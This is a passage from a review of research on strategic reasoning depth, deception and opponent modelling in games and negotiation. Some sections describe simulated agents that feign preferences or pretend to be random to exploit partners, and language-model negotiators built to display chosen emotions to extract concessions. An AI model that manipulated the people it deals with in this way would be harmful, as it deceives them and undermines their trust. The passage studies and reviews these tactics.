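Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij used simulations to measure the benefit of extra levels. Researchers in this field usually call an agent that predicts the next move from past moves level 0, because it attributes no mental states. The depths below follow the guessing game's numbering, which puts this agent at depth 1.

*How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013) tested agents in four competitive games. Agents at depths 2 and 3 clearly outperformed shallower opponents, but depth 4 added little. *Negotiating with Other Minds* (2017) had agents trade coloured chips that they needed to reach their goals on a board, without knowing each other's goals. Depth 2 helped only a little, while depth 3 helped a great deal, because it let an agent consider what its offers would reveal to the partner about its own interests. So a planner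 that stops because one extra level brings little benefit could miss a larger gain at the next level.

#### When people know they face a mind

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested 26 people against programs of different depths. In a game of hide-and-seek, participants had 1.3 seconds to look behind a wall or a tree, and won the round if the hider was there. One program hid at random, choosing one of the two places 65% of the time. The other three, at depths 1, 2 and 3, learned from the participant's choices. Participants also played the same programs in a version described as choosing between two slot machines, with equivalent choices and feedback.

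Over 60 rounds, participants won 1.8 more rounds than they lost in hide-and-seek, and lost 1.3 more than they won on the slot machines. These margins are small, equivalent to winning 51.5% and 48.9% of rounds, but the difference between them was statistically significant. This difference was largest against the depth-2 program and absent against the random one. In hide-and-seek, participants broke even with the depth-3 program and beat the others.

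Participants' choices in hide-and-seek most often fitted a depth-3 model. Depth 2 was about half as common, and depth 4 was very rare. On the slot machines, models without mentalising fitted best, and participants said afterwards that they had been looking for patterns in the sequence. They didn't realise that the machines were responding to them, so being able to reason at depth 3 didn't help.

Participants always played the slot machines after hide-and-seek, so they may have been tired. Devaine and colleagues point out that tiredness or boredom should also have hurt their results against the random program. But that program required no mentalising, so the comparison can't rule out that tired people cut back on the most effortful reasoning.

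#### People can change depth during play

In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) studied 553 people playing games like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Anne notices that Sally favours paper. At depth 1, Anne plays scissors. At depth 2, Sally anticipates this and plays rock. At depth 3, Anne anticipates that and plays paper.

Some participants played against programs set to depth 0, 1 or 2, and the depth could change after each block of 40 rounds. Nobody told them about the changes, yet about 80% adapted to all three depths. They scored lower against deeper programs but still beat them on average. A model fitted to their choices estimated a maximum depth of 3 for 79% of them. The programs never went beyond depth 2, so participants never needed more than depth 3, and the experiment can't show how much deeper they could have gone.

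These depths are well above the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues found. Repeated play gives people feedback on how the opponent thinks, but a single guess about a crowd of strangers does not. A planner should therefore expect a regular opponent to reason more deeply than someone playing for the first time.

### How deeply language models reason

In the two-thirds game, language models tend to guess lower than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18, while people guessed around 37. The winning number among those people would be about 25, so the models would guess too low, though by less than a player who guessed 0.

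A low guess doesn't show how a model reached it. The training data probably includes decades of papers about this game, so the model may have memorized a good answer. The guess also depends on where the reasoning starts. In Teo's own tests of the older Qwen 2.5 models, the largest always guessed about 44.4. That could be a depth-0 player's guess, a little below 50, but two steps of reasoning from 100 also lead to 44.4.

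Teo also had these models play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions typically fall by 0.91 tokens per round as they see others holding back, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model nearly always kept contributing even when the prompt identified the final round. Teo cites another study in which newer models stopped cooperating in the last round, so this weakness may be limited to small or old models.

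*CHBench* (2025) fits the cognitive hierarchy to language models' choices in a range of games. It uses a model's average depth to measure its strategic ability and the variance to measure how stable its behaviour is. But Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, object that in many games, players at different depths make the same choice. Suppose two people have to divide three books. If a depth-0 player asks for two, a depth-1 player asks for the remaining one, and a depth-2 player asks for two again, so the request alone doesn't show whether a player is at depth 0 or depth 2.

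Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games in which nearly every depth up to 10 has its own best choice. In one, each of two players names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player earns 24 extra points for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. A depth-0 player names 70, a depth-1 player names 68, and so on down to 50 at depth 10. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on this and three other games. In some trials, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. In others, the model had to work this out from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models for the trials with the least noisy past moves.

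| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Inferred it from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting, as above | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Undercutting in a ring of five players | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Demanding a share of a fixed sum | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all the lowest scores in the middle column. It computed each step correctly but usually stopped one step short when the opponent reasoned many levels deep. The other models were DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and stronger models than these four are now available. All four could follow a long chain of reasoning when told how long it should be, but in most of the games they were much worse at working out the right length from the opponent's behaviour.

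The models also overthought when the past moves came from a depth-0 opponent. They correctly identified its choice in their written reasoning, but then went several steps too far. In the undercutting game, this can lower a player's score. Against an opponent who names 70, naming 68 earns 92 points, but naming 66 earns only 66, less than the 70 points a player would get by ignoring the opponent.

The models were more accurate when their reasoning stated what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy was 21.4% with such a statement and 10.4% without one. Zhang and Sarkar compared trials in which the model happened to include the statement with trials in which it didn't, so the statement may be a sign of better reasoning rather than its cause.

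### Choosing a depth and revising it

A planner should first check whether the other player's depth of reasoning affects its best action. Sometimes it doesn't, as in the two-person guessing game, where one action is best against everyone. If depth does matter, the planner can assign probabilities to several depths and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. For strangers in an unfamiliar game, the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 is a reasonable starting point. A higher τ is appropriate for experts, high stakes and repeated play. Another level is worth adding if it is likely to change the chosen action and the improvement justifies the extra computation. In the guessing game above, going from depth 3 to depth 4 moves the guess by only about one point.

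During play, the planner can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about how many levels deep the opponent reasons, as the observer in the kitchen did with Maya's goals. Buergi and colleagues' model of how people adapt works this way.

Suppose a planner in the undercutting game considers opponents at depths 0, 1 and 2, who name 70, 68 and 66. It assumes an opponent names the number for their depth 80% of the time and each of the other two numbers 10% of the time. It starts with the cognitive hierarchy's proportions, and then the opponent names 66.

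| Opponent's depth | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Before the move, naming 66 has the highest expected payoff, at 75.4 points, followed by 68 at 75.0. Afterwards, 64 is best at 79.5, so a single observation shifts the planner from depth 2 to depth 3. If the planner had assumed noisier opponents, it would have needed more evidence to switch.

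Opponents also learn as they play. When the same group keeps playing the two-thirds game, the average guess falls towards 0, so the planner should give recent moves more weight than old ones. It should also track how often its predictions fail. If none of its models fits the opponent's moves, the opponent may have a habit the planner hasn't thought of, or may be reasoning more deeply than any of the models assume, perhaps playing like a shallow reasoner on purpose. The planner can then add new models. Gurney and colleagues describe how PsychSim agents can start with a few simple models and add more when those stop working.

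## Planning against someone who wants to be misread

A planner learns about other people mostly from what they do, and anyone who knows this can choose their actions to influence what the planner infers. A buyer who loves a house may act bored while walking through it because she expects the seller to judge how much she would pay by how keen she seems. Pretending helps her more if the seller is watching closely for signs of interest.

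The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided such tricks into "showing the false" and "hiding the true", and *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) applies this division to artificial agents. The buyer shows the false if she praises a different house, and hides the true if she keeps a blank face in every room. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reviews research finding that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth, so either trick can work on them.

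### Feigned preferences

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer enters a maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other, walks to one of them and eats it. The buyer's reward is the fruit's value to it minus the distance walked. The seller watches, then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices.

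A depth-0 buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the walk. A depth-1 seller uses inverse planning to infer the buyer's values from that choice. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that apples are worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8. A depth-2 buyer simulates this inference before choosing.

Suppose an orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and is 9 steps away, while an apple is worth 0.5 and is 1 step away. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that both sides always take their best option, although the buyers in the study used softmax choice.

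| Buyer's first choice | Gain from eating it | Seller's price for an orange | Gain from buying an orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Apple | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

A buyer that walks 9 steps for an orange reveals how much it likes oranges. If it eats the apple instead, the seller learns only that apples are probably worth more than 1 to it, so the best price for each fruit is 5. The buyer gives up 1 point at first by eating a fruit it dislikes, but gains 4 later.

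A depth-3 seller knows that depth-2 buyers take a nearby fruit whatever they prefer, so it learns nothing from that choice and, in the example, would still charge 5. But when a buyer walks a long way for an apple, the seller treats the walk as strong evidence of what the buyer likes, because it would take a lot of effort for a bluff. Outside the maze, a planner can also weigh an action by how much someone who was faking would have had to give up to do it.

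A depth-4 buyer can mislead the sceptical seller in only a few layouts, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise, it behaves much like the depth-2 buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra depth levels off in settings like this one.

Each agent maximised its own payoff while modelling the other, with no reward for deception or suspicion. The researchers conclude that theory of mind leads to deception when combined with conflicting interests, not by itself. All the agents were simulated, so the study does not show how closely people would follow the same pattern.

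### Pretending to be random

Deception can last longer when the two sides meet repeatedly. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated 12 rounds of the ultimatum game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

The simplest senders, at depth 0, are of two kinds. Some make random offers and never react to a refusal. Others start by offering nothing, then lower the offer after an acceptance and raise it after a refusal, but always keep at least some minimum for themselves. A depth-1 receiver can usually tell from the first offer which kind it faces. It refuses low offers from the second kind until the offers improve. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts anything above its own minimum.

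A depth-2 sender takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a sender of the second kind would almost never do. Once the receiver decides the sender is random, the sender drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept and stays there.

The receiver can't detect the deception using Bayes' rule because the true explanation isn't among its hypotheses, just as biscuits weren't among the observer's hypotheses in Maya's kitchen. If there are 11 possible offers, a random sender produces any particular sequence of 12 with probability (1/11)¹². A run of twelve offers of 0.1 is exactly as likely as any scattered sequence, so the receiver never finds evidence against randomness.

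A depth-3 receiver includes the deceptive sender among the types of sender it considers, and deceives it in return. If the receiver would accept almost any offer, it still refuses low ones so that the sender thinks it has a high minimum. Some senders then offer more.

#### When the suspicion is wrong

The depth-3 receiver does worse with simple partners. It needs about five rounds to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the depth-1 receiver, because it has to rule out a trick first.

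The receiver's other mistake does it more harm. Some senders start low and would raise their offers after a refusal. The receiver expects a deceiver to open higher, so it concludes that such a sender is random and accepts most of what it offers. The sender then has no reason to offer more, and the receiver never sees the behaviour that would have corrected its mistake. A shallower receiver would have refused and got a better deal.

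Alon and colleagues suggest that something similar may sustain paranoia in people, who might read too much strategy into simple behaviour and then avoid the situations that would prove them wrong. They haven't tested this on people. The receiver also goes wrong partly because it assumes that every strategic partner reasons exactly one level below it. A receiver that spread its belief over several depths of reasoning, as in the cognitive hierarchy, could still consider that the sender might be simple.

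### An alarm for behaviour the model can't explain

A shallow reasoner can't represent what a deeper one is doing, but it may notice that something is wrong. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave the depth-1 receiver two checks. Both compare the real game with simulated games against each kind of sender the receiver knows.

In one check, the receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, which works better on repetitive data. If the sequence shrinks much more than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive to be random. In the other, the receiver compares its total earnings with its earnings in the simulations. A deceiver can't easily avoid this second check, because it gains little unless the victim ends up with less than expected.

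If no kind of sender on the receiver's list passes both checks, the receiver decides that it is facing someone outside its model. It still doesn't know what the sender is trying to do, but it then refuses every offer for the rest of the game, a policy known as a grim trigger.

The refusal policy helps the receiver only as a threat, since accepting even an offer of 0.1 is better than getting nothing. In the simulations, the depth-2 sender knows about the checks and can predict when they will be triggered, so it varies its offers and gives away more to keep the game going. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretends to be random but earns less by doing so. A receiver that kept its checks secret would lose this benefit and still forgo the offers it refused.

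#### The cost of false alarms

Strict settings also trigger the alarm against senders that really are random. These senders don't respond to refusals, so the receiver gives up the rest of its income for nothing. Lenient settings leave the deceiver more freedom. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that the best one depended on the sender. Against one of the deceivers, some combinations more than halved the receiver's reward compared with having no alarm.

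Some invented numbers show when an alarm is worth having. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a false alarm after four of the 12 rounds costs the receiver 8 × 0.5 = 4. If one random sender in ten sets it off, the average cost is 0.4 per random sender. Suppose the threat makes deceivers offer 0.3 instead of 0.1, which is worth 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 per deceiver. If d is the share of deceivers, the alarm pays when

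2.4 × d > 0.4 × (1 − d)

which means that more than one sender in seven has to be a deceiver. If three random senders in ten set off the alarm, it has to be more than one in three. An alarm that suits a market full of swindlers would therefore be a mistake among friends.

The response could also be milder. The researchers mention a warning shot, which would give an honest partner a chance to explain, and a graded measure of how badly the behaviour fits instead of a yes-or-no alarm. They point out that an unexpectedly generous partner sets off the alarm too, unless the designer makes it respond only to losses.

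### Limiting the damage in advance

An alarm works only after the opponent has done something odd. A planner can also choose a strategy that can't lose much even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong. Such a strategy is easiest to work out in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who does this averages 0 whatever the opponent does. The payoff that a player gets in equilibrium is called the value of the game, here 0. The exploitability of a strategy s is how far it can fall below that value against an opponent who knows it:

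exploitability(s) = value of the game − lowest expected payoff of s against any opponent

Suppose you conclude from watching an opponent that he plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it should earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. But if he starts playing only scissors, paper loses 1 per round.

He may have planned this. Say you played the equilibrium for 20 rounds while you watched him, and he played 12 rocks, 4 papers and 4 scissors. He could expect to lose nothing by building this false habit, because every move averages 0 against the equilibrium. You now play paper every time, and he switches to scissors. If you go by running totals, rock won't look better than paper until five rounds later, and by then you have lost 5 points.

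The simplest compromise is to play paper with probability q and the equilibrium mix otherwise. This earns 0.4q per round if your model is right and loses q per round if he always plays scissors. Both amounts are proportional to q, so lowering q makes the bet smaller without improving the odds. If those are the only two possibilities, the bet is worth making when your model is more than 71% likely to be right (1/1.4).

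#### Restricted Nash responses

There is a better compromise than mixing in the equilibrium. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine that the opponent follows your model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts you most. The best strategy for this altered game is called a restricted Nash response. In a zero-sum game, it is the strategy s that maximises

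p × (payoff of s against the model) + (1 − p) × (lowest payoff of s against any opponent)

At p = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it gives the best response to the model. For the opponent who seems to favour rock, there are only three answers, apart from ties at the boundaries. If p is below 5/9, the answer is to play the equilibrium. If p is between 5/9 and 5/6, it is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. If p is above 5/6, it is to always play paper.

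| Strategy | Earns if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight 1/3, equilibrium otherwise | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The mixture of paper and rock earns twice as much as the simple compromise for the same risk. It leaves out scissors, which does badly against rock, and keeps enough rock to punish an opponent who switches to scissors. It has two thirds of the gain and one third of the risk of always playing paper.

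Johanson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a two-player form of Texas Hold'em poker. They watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for five million hands, and computed a strategy to beat it. They then played each strategy against all seven programs and against a near-equilibrium program. The table shows the results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for strategies designed to beat A60, an especially weak program. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

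| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80, another weak program | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 56 |

The best response beats its target by a huge margin but loses so heavily to everyone else that its average is negative. The restricted response gives up most of that margin but does reasonably well against the others. It isn't always better than the equilibrium, since three of the seven restricted responses averaged less than the equilibrium's 56. The restricted responses were more useful as a set. A program that learned during play which of four to use did better than the near-equilibrium program against two opponents that nobody had modelled, while the same program did poorly against them when given four best responses instead.

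#### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed setting a limit on the possible loss and choosing the best strategy within it. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response is the best strategy for some such limit, and it is much easier to compute in a large game.

A stricter player might refuse any expected loss over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that such a player can still exploit an opponent who makes "gifts", meaning mistakes that lose even to an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because no move loses on average to the equilibrium, so any attempt to exploit a habit carries a risk. If the game had a fourth move that lost 1 point to each of the other three, an opponent who played it once would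 give an equilibrium player a point. That player could then risk the point by playing paper for one round, and even if the opponent played scissors, the expected total would be no worse than 0. The player can risk only the winnings expected from gifts, not points won by luck.

Computing an exact equilibrium is impractical in a game as large as full poker, so Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, use the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy as the floor. More recent methods adjust the risk during play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that recomputes its restricted response as it observes more hands, and adjusts the restriction according to its confidence in the model. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every strategy the agent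 tries, even those used only to gather information, must stay above a fixed floor. An error in the model can then reduce the agent's gains but can't push its expected result below the floor.

These guarantees apply to two-player games in which the players' interests are directly opposed. In a negotiation, both sides can gain, and a negotiator's only protection against a bad deal is being willing to leave without a deal.

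### Anger as a bargaining move

Negotiators also watch each other's emotional expressions, which are often easier to fake than a long walk for an apple. Because people infer what someone wants from sincere expressions, as an earlier section described, a negotiator has a reason to fake them.

In 2004, Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead reported experiments in which people negotiated by computer with an opponent whose messages were angry, happy or neutral. People conceded more to the angry opponent than to the happy one because they took anger as a sign that the opponent wouldn't go much lower. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* points out that showing anger and feeling it have different effects. Showing anger tends to help a negotiator, but in that paper's experiments, people who had been made angry got worse results. A negotiator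 would therefore do best to show anger without feeling it.

Faking anger would stop working if every seller did it. Suppose 30% of sellers really can't go lower, and they show anger 60% of the time, while other sellers show it 10% of the time. An angry seller is then at her limit with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. If the other sellers learn that anger brings concessions and start showing it 60% of the time too, the probability drops back to 0.30. A sensible buyer would then ignore the anger, just as the depth-3 seller ignores the nearby apple.

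Faking an emotion can also hurt the faker. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef found in 2013 that when negotiators faked anger, their counterparts trusted them less and so demanded more than they did from negotiators who showed no emotion. Negotiators who made themselves feel the anger got the usual benefit and seemed tougher. So people can sometimes tell the difference, at least when the acting is superficial, and they punish faking much as the receiver punishes a suspicious sender.

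Even sincere anger is an unreliable tool:

- It can bring concessions now and trouble later. Research summarised in *Anger Expression in Negotiation* found that people who faced it were less satisfied and less willing to negotiate with the same person again.
- It can backfire when the angry person has little power over the other's outcome, according to studies cited in *Emotional reactions of peers influence decisions about fairness in adolescence*.
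- *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace* reviews evidence that anger helps in competitive negotiations and hurts in cooperative ones. In one of the studies it covers, European Americans conceded more to an angry opponent, while people of East Asian background conceded less, apparently because they judged the anger inappropriate.
- In *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, an experiment with the ultimatum game, people offered more to happy faces than to angry ones.

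A partner model that always treats anger as a sign of a firm limit will therefore often be wrong, even when nobody is faking.

#### Language models told to be angry

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) had language-model agents haggle over 350 real products. The prompt assigned the buyer and the seller one of six emotional states each, and the researchers tested all 36 combinations on five models. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations. Happy buyers reached a deal most often, in 28.91% of negotiations, but paid more than fearful buyers.

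The assigned emotion changed what these buyers wrote, how their offers moved and when they walked away. They were not bluffing as a calm negotiator might, by shouting and then accepting a fair price. The instruction to be angry seems to have given the model the drawbacks of feeling anger as well as the display.

*EmoMAS* (2026) combines several specialised agents to choose which emotion a language-model negotiator should express as the conversation develops, such as anger to signal resolve or sadness to win a concession. *EmoDistill* (2026) describes an agent that learns from recorded negotiations between language models. One part learns which emotion to use at each stage, and another learns how to express it in a bargaining message. The paper treats emotion both as a weakness an opponent can exploit and as a move an agent can control.

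In a negotiation, the feelings such an agent displays are evidence of its strategy, but not necessarily of its limits. If the program shows sadness whenever sadness has worked before, its sadness is mostly evidence of what worked on earlier partners. Its offers are better evidence of its limits, especially offers that would leave it worse off if accepted.

### Understanding an opponent or feeling for them

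Adam Galinsky and three colleagues asked in 2008 whether negotiators do better by modelling what an opponent thinks or by sharing what he feels. In one of their exercises, a buyer and an owner negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the owner would accept, so a deal on price alone was impossible. But the owner needed money for a long sailing trip and would want a job when he came back, and the buyer's company needed managers, so they could agree on a lower price plus a job.

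The researchers told some buyers to imagine what the owner was thinking and others to imagine what he was feeling. Among buyers who imagined his thoughts, 76% reached a deal, compared with 54% of those who imagined his feelings and 39% of those who received neither instruction. Imagining the opponent's thoughts also raised the total value the two sides shared in a negotiation over several issues. Empathy was less useful and sometimes reduced the negotiator's own gains.

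This doesn't necessarily conflict with the *Perspective Mistaking* experiments, where imagining another person's view didn't improve accuracy, because a buyer who wonders why the owner is selling can ask him.

Galinsky and colleagues did not test which approach works better against an opponent who is faking. Empathy looks riskier, because a negotiator who shares an opponent's distress may concede before considering whether it is real. A negotiator who asks what the money is for might get a false answer, but she can check it by offering the job.

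## When everyone is modelling everyone else

A planner that learns an opponent's habits relies on those habits lasting long enough to be useful. They may not last if the opponent is learning too, because each side changes its behaviour based on its predictions, which changes what the other side has to predict.

Matching pennies is the simplest game with this problem. Ada and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Ada wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each expects the other to repeat their last move and plays the best response.

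| Round | Ada expects from Ben | Ben expects from Ada | Ada plays | Ben plays | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Heads | Heads | – |
| 2 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Ben |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails | Ada |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Ben |
| 5 | Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Ada |

From round 2 on, exactly one of them predicts correctly and wins. The loser then switches sides, which makes the winner's next prediction wrong.

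A better model of the other player helps only for a while. If Ada notices that Ben always plays the opposite of her last move, she can alternate heads and tails and win every round until he notices. However clever they become, they can't both correctly predict the other's exact move. If Ada correctly expects Ben to play heads, she plays heads too, but if Ben had correctly expected that, he would have played tails.

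Both players can be right about each other's probabilities. In equilibrium, each plays heads half the time and expects the same of the other. But a player who expects exactly 50% heads does equally well with either side of the coin, so she has no particular reason to keep playing each side half the time. If she expects 51% heads, she should play the same side every time.

### Why prediction and best response conflict

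In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who start a repeated game without knowing each other's strategies can learn to predict each other and end up playing almost as they would in an equilibrium. Each player has a prior over the strategies the other might use for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. The result holds if each prior gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

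The condition is hard to meet, as Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. Suppose Ada thinks Ben will always play heads, always play tails, or toss the coin each time. If she gives some weight to all three, her best plan is to watch him and match whatever he seems to be doing. That plan isn't one of the three, so if Ben has the same list for Ada, he has ruled out what she will do, and she has ruled out his plan in the same way. They could add "watch and respond" to their lists, but the best response to the longer list would be even more complicated.

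Nachbar proved that this happens with any list that is neutral, which roughly means that it doesn't depend on the payoffs and treats the players and their moves alike. The list must also include trivial variants of each strategy and a deterministic version of any strategy that randomises. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the result holds however patient the players are, and in many other games it holds if they care mostly about the near future. It shows that keeping an open mind about the opponent isn't enough to guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail.

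Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy on the list. With that weaker requirement, they can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games. This class includes coordination games, such as when two people keep meeting in a corridor and want to pass on different sides.

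*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) allows players any beliefs and any learning rule based on observed moves. In its version of matching pennies, the stakes are treats such as ice cream and milk shakes, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each result. Suppose the history so far leads Ben to expect heads from Ada with probability 0.127. If he is perfectly rational, he will toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him at that probability. His tastes could take any of infinitely many values, while the history allows only a finite number of predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero. He therefore chooses one side with certainty. Ada does the same, and they can't both predict the other's move correctly.

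The general theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. A small random amount is added to each payoff before play begins. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

If Ada and Ben each play the best response to the other's past frequencies in ordinary matching pennies, the long-run average approaches 50% heads for both, so an outside observer might see nothing wrong even while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move. The proof also depends on perfect rationality. It doesn't apply to players who follow softmax choice, because they randomise without needing an exact tie.

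### Agents whose models include their equals

To give every player a grain of truth, a theorist needs a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe a small set of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in it cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever Ada believes about which of these strategies Ben is using, her best response is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat is added, her best response may lie outside it.

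Their larger solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) in *Reflective Oracles*. It answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. When the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then gives the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against a prediction of itself, and the oracle's random answers produce the equilibrium.

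Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. The set includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow, as well as best responses to beliefs about the set, because a program can use the oracle to find them. A player can therefore reason about opponents that are as sophisticated as itself.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies the proof. It also explains why the earlier theorems don't rule out this solution. Nachbar's theorem requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic version, and some strategies in this set have none. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can vary continuously,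 but here the set of possibilities is countable, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that two moves tie exactly.

Convergence is harder when the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ben always plays heads while Ada repeats heads, heads, tails, winning two thirds of the rounds. Ada could win more by always playing heads, and Ben by always playing tails. But if each believes strongly enough from the start that breaking the routine would bring permanent disaster, neither will ever break it. Players avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that agents who do this eventually play close to an equilibrium in any computable game.

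No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one increasingly closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. The players also have to share the same oracle, because a game may have several consistent sets of mutual predictions and the oracle determines which one everybody uses. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture.

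#### One's own choice as evidence

Most planners choose their next action without predicting it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, since other agents are predicting those actions too. Such an agent can notice that it resembles another agent. For example, two AI agents might run on the same language model, or have arrived separately at the same way of solving a problem. One agent's decision is then evidence about what the other will decide.

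An agent's best action can change if it expects the other agent's choice to match its own. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. If it instead thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so it should cooperate when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For two exact copies in the same situation, q is close to 1.

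Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, so they also consider what their actions indicate. The researchers prove that, under a "grain of truth" assumption, such agents settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are.

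But an agent has to estimate q from evidence. The Overcooked agents learned by the same method but then walked opposite ways round the kitchen, so they would have been wrong to assume a high q. An agent that cooperates because it overestimates how much the other resembles it is projecting in a harmful way.

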